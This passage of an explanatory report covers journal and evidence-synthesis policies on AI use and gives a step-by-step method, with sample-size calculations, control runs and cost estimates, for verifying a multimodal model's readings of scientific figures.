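Springer Nature accepts "limited use of manuscript content" if the tool's privacy terms and settings are good enough. A reviewer could perhaps ask such a tool whether panel A supports a tenfold difference between the cells. Models are better at this kind of guided checking than at reviewing a whole paper. The reviewer would still have to judge the answer, because Springer Nature forbids delegating the critique itself.

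Conferences can decide whether to use AI in peer review instead of leaving the choice to individual reviewers. AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, describe this as the largest deployment so far. The organisers ran the AI, so individual reviewers did not have to upload anything for it.

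Bans may become harder to defend as AI reviews improve. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, choosing human reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two other comparisons, which had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria. None of these comparisons shows how well AI checks figures, since a review can be better overall and still miss an arrow that leads to the wrong box.

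Research by the publisher Frontiers found that most peer reviewers already used AI (Library Learning Space, 2026). In April 2026, Frontiers issued guidance that it presents as an alternative to simple lists of what is and isn't allowed.

### The Springer Nature and DeepMind assistant

A publisher can also provide the AI tool itself, so reviewers do not need to send manuscripts to an outside chatbot. On 26 October 2026, Springer Nature and Google DeepMind announced they were designing an assistant for peer reviewers. According to *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026), it will help reviewers navigate a manuscript, analyse large amounts of text, charts and figures, and identify parts that may need closer attention.

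The assistant uses DeepMind's Gemini models and draws on Google's experience with two earlier tools, ScholarPeer and Deep Review. It runs only on Springer Nature's private Gemini Enterprise platform, and the companies say the content they use to develop and test it stays there. This resolves much of the confidentiality problem.

The assistant's accuracy is unknown. The announcement describes a prototype in testing and gives no error rates. The published result for Deep Review's predecessor comes from mathematical proofs, so it is a poor guide to how well the assistant will read charts.

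Deciding which parts of a paper need attention is also the task multimodal models did worst at in the study of 31 papers with real contradictions. A useful test would measure how many known figure–text contradictions the assistant catches and how many sound figures it wrongly flags. It would also compare reviewers' performance with and without the assistant, because they may check unflagged figures less carefully.

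### Extracting data for a systematic review

The most demanding rules apply to systematic reviews and come from a set of recommendations called Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE). Four organisations that produce such reviews, including Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, support RAISE's aims and set out their own position in a statement by Flemyng and colleagues.

Teams may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and the statement explicitly includes extracting numerical data. A team that has a model read bar heights from a chart would have to declare it, even if a person checked every value.

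The report should name the tool, its version and the date of use, and explain what the team used it for. It should also describe the tool's limitations and any steps the team took to verify its output. The team should disclose any interest it has in the tool and, where practical, publish the prompts and outputs. Flemyng and colleagues provide a template for setting out most of this in the protocol, the plan a team writes before starting a review.

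The team also has to justify its choice of tool with evidence that the tool works for the intended purpose. Evidence from material similar to the team's own counts for more, and a team that is unsure may need to run a pilot. By that standard, a high score on a general chart benchmark would be poor support for using a model to read doses from logarithmic axes. The statement sets no minimum accuracy or pilot size.

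Flemyng and colleagues treat the use of AI as a trade-off that depends on the time and people available and the harm that errors could do. In rapid reviews, one of their examples, a single person often screens the abstracts, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Using AI as a second screener could reduce that risk. If a model supplies the only reading of a figure, however, its mistakes go straight into the analysis. Review authors are accountable for the decision to use AI and for its effect on the findings.

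### Do researchers know the rules?

Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, published *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* on 8 October 2026. The report presents a survey of 4,003 researchers at US institutions from late 2025. Torres summarises its findings as showing that researchers are adopting AI rapidly while institutional governance lags behind, and that the clearest need is for coordination among faculty, libraries, IT departments and research-integrity staff, more than for any single policy.

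The finding is plausible, but the sample may not be typical because it represents only about 2% of the more than 210,000 people Ithaka S+R had planned to survey. The survey is also a year old, and habits have probably changed since.

University leaders describe a similar gap. Whitford (2026), in *From AI Use to Funding Cuts*, reports that roughly seven in ten provosts (chief academic officers) use AI in their own work at least weekly, but only one in ten said their institution had a centralised AI strategy.

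Oxford University Press surveyed about 2,600 researchers, and almost three-quarters saw a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use to journals, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their use. Confusion probably explains some of that, though some authors may prefer not to say. A paper without an AI declaration could therefore still contain a figure legend that a model wrote.

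### Responsibility without a set check

Most of the rules tell people to verify AI output but not how. Elsevier is more specific about some tasks. Authors must check that AI-generated references are real and correct, and someone who knows both languages and the science should check a translation. No equivalent rule tells authors to compare an AI-drafted figure legend with the axes, the key and the underlying data.

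In Elsevier's suggested declaration, authors state that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. An author who skimmed a fluent legend and saw nothing wrong could sign it honestly. A general duty to review is a weak safeguard, since many participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment accepted false answers even though checking them was their only task.

There are reasons to keep the rules general. A detailed procedure for checking survival curves would be useless for a circuit diagram, and a procedure based on the weaknesses of current models would soon be out of date. Holding authors responsible also gives them a strong reason to find a way of checking figures that works.

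A journal may retract a paper even when an author blames AI tools for its errors. Li (李, 2026), in *彭科：用好学术诚信检测工具，把风险挡在投稿前*, reports a talk in which Peng Ke, of a research-exchange institute in Guangdong, described a retraction by the journal *Cell Reports*. An author had reported problems with the paper's images and said that they had been introduced by accident while preparing and assembling the figures and using AI tools. The journal then found several more problems. Peng also listed undisclosed AI use and an inadequate explanation of the underlying data. The account is second-hand, Peng was presenting his institute's own checking software, and the AI had helped to prepare the figures, not to interpret them.

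A record of the work would give editors more evidence than a signed declaration. Elsevier advises authors to keep their prompts, the AI's output and evidence of their own editing, such as tracked changes. These records could show whether anyone corrected a draft legend, but authors have to provide them only if an editor asks.

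## What review should come before relying on a model's account of a figure?

How much review a model's account of a figure needs depends on how the reader will use the account. A reader who only wants to know the type of plot can check the answer against the legend. Anyone who plans to copy a value into a table, or tell an author that a figure contradicts the text, should check each statement they rely on against the figure and read the critical values themselves.

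The procedure described here has eight steps. No published test seems to cover all of them together, and some have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide how much harm an error could do | Inference |
| 2. Supply each panel separately, from the original file | Tests on figures |
| 3. Name the figure and the claim to check | Tests on figures for naming the figure, inference for the claim |
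| 4. Ask for a location for each statement, and allow "unreadable" | Tests for allowing it, mostly inference for locations |
| 5. Check each statement against the figure | Tests on figures |
| 6. Read critical values before seeing the model's | Tests on other tasks, mainly medical images |
| 7. Recompute results with code or source data | Indirect evidence |
| 8. Record the model, prompt and corrections | Inference |

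*A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles* (Debonneuil, 2026) describes a program that has gpt-5.6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, read each panel twice. The program draws both readings back onto the figure and flags doubtful results for a person to check. In a test on 99 survival figures from mammal studies published between 1961 and 2021, 96 readings were correct. The program flagged 29 figures, including all 3 failures.

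### Preparing the request

Suppose a meta-analyst wants to check the invented paper's claim that mutant cells tolerate ten times as much drug as normal cells, and to copy values from both panels. Panel A has the two survival curves on a logarithmic dose axis, and panel B has the bar chart of a stress protein.

The analyst first decides what size of error would matter, because setting the limit beforehand makes it harder to excuse a bad reading later. Mixing up the solid and dashed lines would reverse the claim, so no such error is acceptable. For the doses, an error of 10% might be tolerable. To stay within that limit, the model has to place each crossing within about 17 pixels if each tenfold step on the axis is 400 pixels long, as in the earlier example.

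Next, the analyst crops each panel from the original image file. When Debonneuil did this for images with two panels, the average vertical gap between the extracted and true survival curves fell from 5.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Each crop has to include everything needed to read it, including any legend that sits in a neighbouring panel. When the program failed to attach such a legend, the model named the curves by colour, and Debonneuil could not match 10 of 180 curves to their groups.

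Uploading a figure on its own works better than uploading the whole page. Oamen and colleagues gave eight models 100 figures, once as separate images without captions and once as part of their PDF pages. Every model described the figures less well on the page, with drops ranging from 5 points out of 100 for Qwen3-VL-235B to 28 for Phi-4 Multimodal. GPT-5.2 dropped 12 points. Rotating a figure lowered scores by 19 points on average, so it is worth turning a sideways scan upright before uploading it.

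The request should name the figure and the comparison to make, but not the expected answer. Naming the figure greatly improved error detection in *When Figures Disagree with Text*. A question such as "Does panel A confirm the tenfold difference?" invites the model to agree. A more neutral request would ask for the dose at which each line crosses 50% survival and leave the analyst to calculate the ratio.

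It should also ask where each value comes from. For panel A, the answer should give the line, the two axis marks on either side of the crossing, and how far the crossing lies between them. Some evidence suggests that tying answers to marked positions helps. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2025) built a system that numbers the molecules in a chemical drawing so that a model can refer to them. When they gave the positions as text instead, the system's score for extracting reactions exactly fell from 82.2% to 79.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and by 7 to 8 points with two other models.

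The analyst should ask the model to write "unreadable" for anything it can't make out. Some models then decline questions they could have answered, as the small model tested by Ahmed and colleagues did. But an unnecessary "unreadable" is usually less harmful than an invented value, because the analyst knows where to look.

Asking for every value separately is probably unnecessary. In *GPT-4 performance on querying scientific publications* (Tao, Osman and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 86.9% of questions about the text of HIV papers when it received all 60 at once, and 77.6% when it received them one at a time. With single questions, it more often reported something that the paper did not contain. For charts, *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 7.4% on average when it read one value per request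 and by 7.2% when it filled in a whole table. Values near the end of a table tended to be less accurate, so one request per panel is a sensible compromise.

### Checking the answer

Suppose the model returns these six statements about the invented figure:

| Statement | Location given | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The dashed line shows mutant cells | Legend | Correct |
| Normal cells fall to 50% at 3.2 micromolar | Solid line, halfway from 1 to 10 | Correct |
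| Mutant cells fall to 50% at 55 micromolar | Dashed line, halfway from 10 to 100 | Wrong, because the model treated the axis as linear |
| Mutant cells tolerate 17 times as much drug | Calculated from the two doses | Wrong, because it uses the 55 |
| Panel B's error bars are standard errors | Caption | Unconfirmed until the analyst reads the methods section |
| Mutant cells pump the drug out | None | Not shown in either panel |

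The locations make the errors easier to diagnose. The model found the right point on the dashed line but converted it wrongly, so the analyst can correct the dose to 32 micromolar without measuring again. The last row has no location, which shows that the statement came from somewhere other than the figure.

Drawing the values back onto the image is a quick way to check many of them. The 55 would appear 96 pixels to the right of the real crossing, which is easy to see. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* tested this kind of overlay with 12 people. They marked known points on the axes, the software displayed a small model's readings as movable points, and they dragged any misplaced point to the right position. An experimenter had to confirm that every point was accurate to the pixel before they could move on. A chart with 15 values took 33 seconds on average, barely longer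 than one with 6, because marking the axes took most of the time. *ChartRevive* (2026) describes a similar tool that also lets users edit the chart's design.

An overlay wouldn't reveal that the model had swapped the two cell types, because both points would still land exactly on a line. Debonneuil notes that comparing points with the figure's ink can't show which of two neighbouring lines a curve should follow, or that a curve is missing. The analyst therefore has to check the legend and count the lines separately.

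The analyst should write down their own reading of each critical value before opening the model's answer, since people who see an AI's suggestion first tend to accept its mistakes. In this example, the critical values are the two doses, the three bar heights and the length of the error bars. If the analyst reads 31 micromolar and the model says 55, the analyst should measure the crossing again with digitising software rather than average the two readings.

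Code can then calculate the ratio of the doses from the corrected values. If the authors have published the results of the nine experiments behind each bar, code can also determine what the error bars represent. Bars of 6 units are standard errors if the standard deviation of those results is 18 units, and standard deviations if it is 6 units.

Rerunning a paper's code shows only that the figure follows from that code, which may itself contain errors. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026) reports an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science that found substantive coding errors in 26, although 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. Digitising software can also fail without warning. Debonneuil ran SurvdigitizeR, an automatic program, on 32 artificial survival plots, and it was badly wrong on 9 of them, for example because it merged curves that touched. Debonneuil's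 final method uses the program's output only where it agrees with the model's reading.

The last step is to keep a record of the image files, the exact model and its settings, the prompt, the unedited answer and every correction. The corrections show how often the model was wrong on this kind of figure, and the rest helps with any disclosure that a publisher requires. One run of 30 AI reviews in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had no raw output, and 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not tell whether the findings had been edited and excluded the run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, report that only 38% of 24 automated research systems release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

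### Control runs

A control run repeats a request with the input deliberately changed so that the user knows how the model should respond. According to *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026), a model that uses the evidence should change its answer when the evidence changes, keep it when only irrelevant formatting changes, and abstain when the evidence is missing.

Four controls would suit the invented figure:

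| Control | Change | Good response | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Send the request for panel A without the panel | Says that no image arrived | A fluent answer doesn't show that an upload worked |
| Blurred label | Blur both names in panel A's legend | Says it can't tell which line is which | The model may guess labels, so a person must read all of them |
| Altered caption | State in panel B's caption that the protein falls at the high dose | Reports the rise and mentions the conflict | The model may repeat a caption when asked to check it |
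| Missing element | Ask how significant the difference marked by panel B's asterisk is | Says that there is no asterisk | The model may adopt the user's mistakes, so requests should assume as little as possible |

Each control should be run in a new chat, with no hint that anything has changed, because a warning can change the behaviour being tested. Asadi and colleagues found that models answered visual questions much less accurately when told there was no image and asked to guess than when the question implied there was one.

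A model that fails a control may still answer some questions correctly. For example, one that guesses blurred labels may read sharp curves well. The no-image control needs particular care because the analyst also has to compare the model's answer with the one it gave for the real panel. If both answers give the mutant cells' dose as 32 micromolar, the model may not have used the panel, but a match is only an indirect sign of a mirage, as it was for Ben-Levi and colleagues.

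Matches are even weaker evidence when many papers share the same answer. When Tao and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers against the wrong papers, 62.9% still counted as correct, mostly because the answer to many questions was nearly always "no", zero or an empty list. A control therefore works best with a question whose answer few other papers would share, such as the exact dose at which two curves cross.

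Another useful control is to swap in a similar figure from a different paper. Ahmed and colleagues' retrained models were worst at catching this kind of mix-up.

Controls are better at exposing frequent failures than at ruling out rare ones. In Oamen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 so rarely acknowledged blurred labels that a single blurred-label control would probably expose the problem. But it followed false captions on only 11% of claims, and a model with that failure rate would pass five independent caption controls 56% of the time (0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56). The studies behind these controls measured how models behave in general, so we can only infer whether running the controls on one's own figures leads to fewer errors.

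### How many statements to check

An analyst with thousands of readouts may want to check a random sample and accept the rest. Suppose a share p of all the model's statements is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen statements contain none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Solving for p gives:

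p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If 30 statements contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. It takes 59 error-free statements to show that the rate is below 5%, and 149 to show that it is below 2%.

The numbers rise if the sample contains errors:

| Errors found | Statements needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 2% |
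|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 |

The analyst should choose a row before checking begins. Checking 59 statements, finding an error and then carrying on to 93 gives the model a second chance to pass, which weakens the guarantee. Small projects need fewer checks because each one covers a larger part of the total. In a project with 200 statements, checking 51 and finding no errors is enough to show that fewer than 10 are wrong.

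Statements about the same figure are usually not independent. If the model misses a logarithmic axis, every dose it reads from that axis will be wrong. For m statements from each figure, with a correlation r between their errors, the sample is worth roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If errors in statements from the same figure have a correlation of 0.5, sixty statements from ten figures provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 16% instead of 5%. Taking one statement from each of 59 figures avoids this problem.

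An error-free sample made up mostly of axis titles and legend entries is weak evidence that the model reads doses correctly, so critical values need a separate sample. The person checking can also miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors, finding none in 59 statements shows only that the true error rate is below about 6%. If they catch 40%, as the people with AI explanations did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, the upper limit is about 12%.

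Debonneuil found no problems in a sample of 70 unflagged figures, but this does not rule out problems in others. The upper bound on the problem rate would be 4.2% if the figures were independent, and is somewhat higher because several came from the same articles. Claude also judged each reading before Debonneuil checked it, which could have made mistakes harder to notice.

A sample tells the analyst only about the model and the kind of figure it came from. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* shows how badly a result can transfer. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the largest value in each chart:

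| Model | Scatter | Bar | Line | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

A team that tested Gemini on bar charts and then used it on radar charts, which arrange their axes like the spokes of a wheel, would get about seven times the error it expected. Switching to GPT-4.1 would reduce the error on radar charts but increase it on bar charts. Newer models are probably more accurate than these two, but there is little reason to assume that they are equally accurate on every type of chart.

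Even the same type of chart can be much harder for a model to read when the values aren't printed on it. Gemini's average error on one set of charts was 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without them. A new sample is therefore needed when the model, the type of figure or any setting that could affect accuracy changes. Companies can also update or withdraw a model, so Debonneuil published the prompt and raw responses to let others test a replacement on the same material.

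### Using a second model as checker

A second model can reduce the number of missed errors, but usually by less than its own accuracy suggests. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the errors in a set of figure profiles. If their misses are independent, both models miss 4% of the errors (20% × 20%). If they miss exactly the same errors, adding the second model leaves the miss rate at 20%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the two models miss and r is the correlation between their misses:

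both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With 20% for each model, the formula simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16r. The next table applies it to correlations measured in two studies. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge written claims. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 open models on questions about images, mostly everyday photographs.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Both miss | First model's misses caught by the second |
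|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, different model families | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Bugaud, different families | 0.53 | 12.5% | 38% |
| Bugaud, same family | 0.67 | 14.7% | 26% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

Bugaud's correlations are probably the better guide to figures because they come from images, but neither study used figures from research papers. Gorbett and colleagues' two values come from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. The average correlation for the models' written answers was 0.25.

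Using a second model from another company as a checker is sensible but doesn't achieve much alone. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families. When they came from the same family, the figure was 9.8% with one kind of classifier and 8.4% with another. The second model's accuracy generally matters more than who made it. More accurate models may also share more of their mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

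Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. No voting rule can produce the right answer when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that the correlation between pairs of models understated how often all the models were wrong on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science.

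Different models seem to fail at visual tasks for similar reasons. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 503 visual reasoning tasks that at least 5 of 24 models had failed. On the median task, 80% of the failures had the same cause. Models can give different wrong answers for the same reason, so comparing their answers could still have revealed some of these failures.

Song's experiment is the best evidence for using a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing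 its own work.

The checker's task also matters. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models judge answers to questions about medical images. When asked whether an answer was correct, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones, and all six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models'. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again was not a reliable remedy, because the model repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

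Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They took two competing answers, worked out what the image would have to show for each to be true, and asked only about that detail. In the invented figure, the competing doses are 32 and 55 micromolar, which lie halfway and about three-quarters of the way between the axis marks for 10 and 100. The checker can be asked, without seeing either dose, how far between those marks the dashed line crosses, and an answer of "halfway" would support 32.

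In an early version, this question caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. With a fairly accurate model, it would overturn more right answers than it caught wrong ones. If a checker had accepted 1,000 answers and 900 were right, the question would catch about 24 wrong answers and overturn about 109 right ones. A person should therefore recheck the figure whenever the checker objects, and no value should be changed automatically. A later version led the models to accept even fewer wrong answers.

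*VeriHarness* (2026) offers an explanation for why a model can sometimes usefully check its own work. When checking, it may see several conflicting answers, focus on a single claim, or look up and recompute something the first attempt skipped. Each of these gives it something to work with that the first attempt lacked, whereas asking "Are you sure?" does not.

Gorbett and colleagues describe another quick test that needs no answer key. In separate chats, the user asks a model to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "mutant cells reach 50% survival at a higher dose than normal cells" and the same sentence with "lower". If the model accepts both, at least one answer is wrong. But if it has mixed up the lines for mutant and normal cells, it will probably accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same to the user as a confident correct answer.

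A second reading is therefore useful when it disagrees with the first, and the same model can do both. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) uses the spread between repeated readings to show which values are unreliable, and combining the readings improved accuracy by up to 23% in relative terms. Debonneuil's program flags a figure if its two readings differ noticeably or if there are other warning signs, such as a curve that ends too early. Only 3 of the 29 flagged survival figures were failures, but checking those 29 is much less work than checking all 99.

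### What the review costs

Chen and colleagues provide the best comparison of checking AI output with reading figures from scratch. Four annotators processed 424 chemical graphics containing 3,613 reactions. They extracted the reactions by hand, corrected all of the AI system's output, or corrected only the 35% of reactions for which the system's confidence was medium or low.

| Method | Time per graphic | Accuracy |
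|---|---|---|
| Extract everything by hand | 34 minutes | 98.4% |
| Check and correct everything | 11 minutes | 99.4% |
| Check and correct only doubtful reactions | 4 minutes | 96.6% |

Checking all of the system's reactions took a third of the time needed to do the work by hand and left fewer errors, about 6 per 1,000 reactions compared with 16. Checking only the doubtful reactions was even faster but left 34 errors per 1,000. Without review, 18% of the system's reactions were wrong.

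Savings on this scale are unlikely for an ordinary chart. The graphics contained more than eight reactions on average, and drawing a molecule takes much longer than reading a bar. The system also had a separately trained program that estimated confidence far more reliably than the model itself did. Reviewing the 20% of reactions with the lowest confidence scores found 68% of the errors. Someone using a chat app has no such program and would have to rely on weaker signs, such as disagreement between readings.

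For simple charts, the time saved may be only seconds. People in the overlay study took 36 seconds to check a line chart with 15 values, while users of an older tool without a multimodal model took about 58 seconds for 9 values. The two studies used different people and charts, so the difference is only a rough guide.

Using a model saves time only if:

prompting + checking + correcting < reading the figure oneself

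Using the model probably wouldn't save time on the invented figure alone. If cropping the panels and writing the request take 4 minutes, checking takes 3 and correcting takes 1, the total is 8 minutes, while measuring the six critical values with digitising software might take 6. The next figure of the same kind might take 5 minutes with the model because the request is already written, so the model would start to save time.

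When the analyst reads the critical values before seeing the model's answers, using the model adds some time, because the analyst does all the reading and must also prompt the model and compare the answers. The benefit for those values is a second reading that may catch a mistake.

Checking a sample is worth the time only if the analyst wants to leave some statements unchecked. At a minute each, 59 checks take about an hour, and the control runs might take another 20 minutes. In Chen and colleagues' study, checking only the doubtful reactions saved about 7 minutes per graphic compared with checking everything. At that rate, the analyst would recover the 79 minutes of preparation after 12 graphics, or after 79 graphics if each saved only one minute.

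The model's fee is usually the smallest part of the cost. A single reading in Debonneuil's method costs $0.001 to $0.003 per figure, while 33 seconds of checking by a researcher paid $30 an hour costs about $0.28, roughly a hundred times as much. A system with a higher fee can therefore cost less overall. Debonneuil also tested KMGen, which uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write and refine image-processing code for each plot. KMGen cost $2.88 per plot on average, but on five artificial plots it differed from the true curve by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the cheaper method. At $30 an hour, KMGen would be worth its price if the extra accuracy saved about six minutes of checking and correction per plot.
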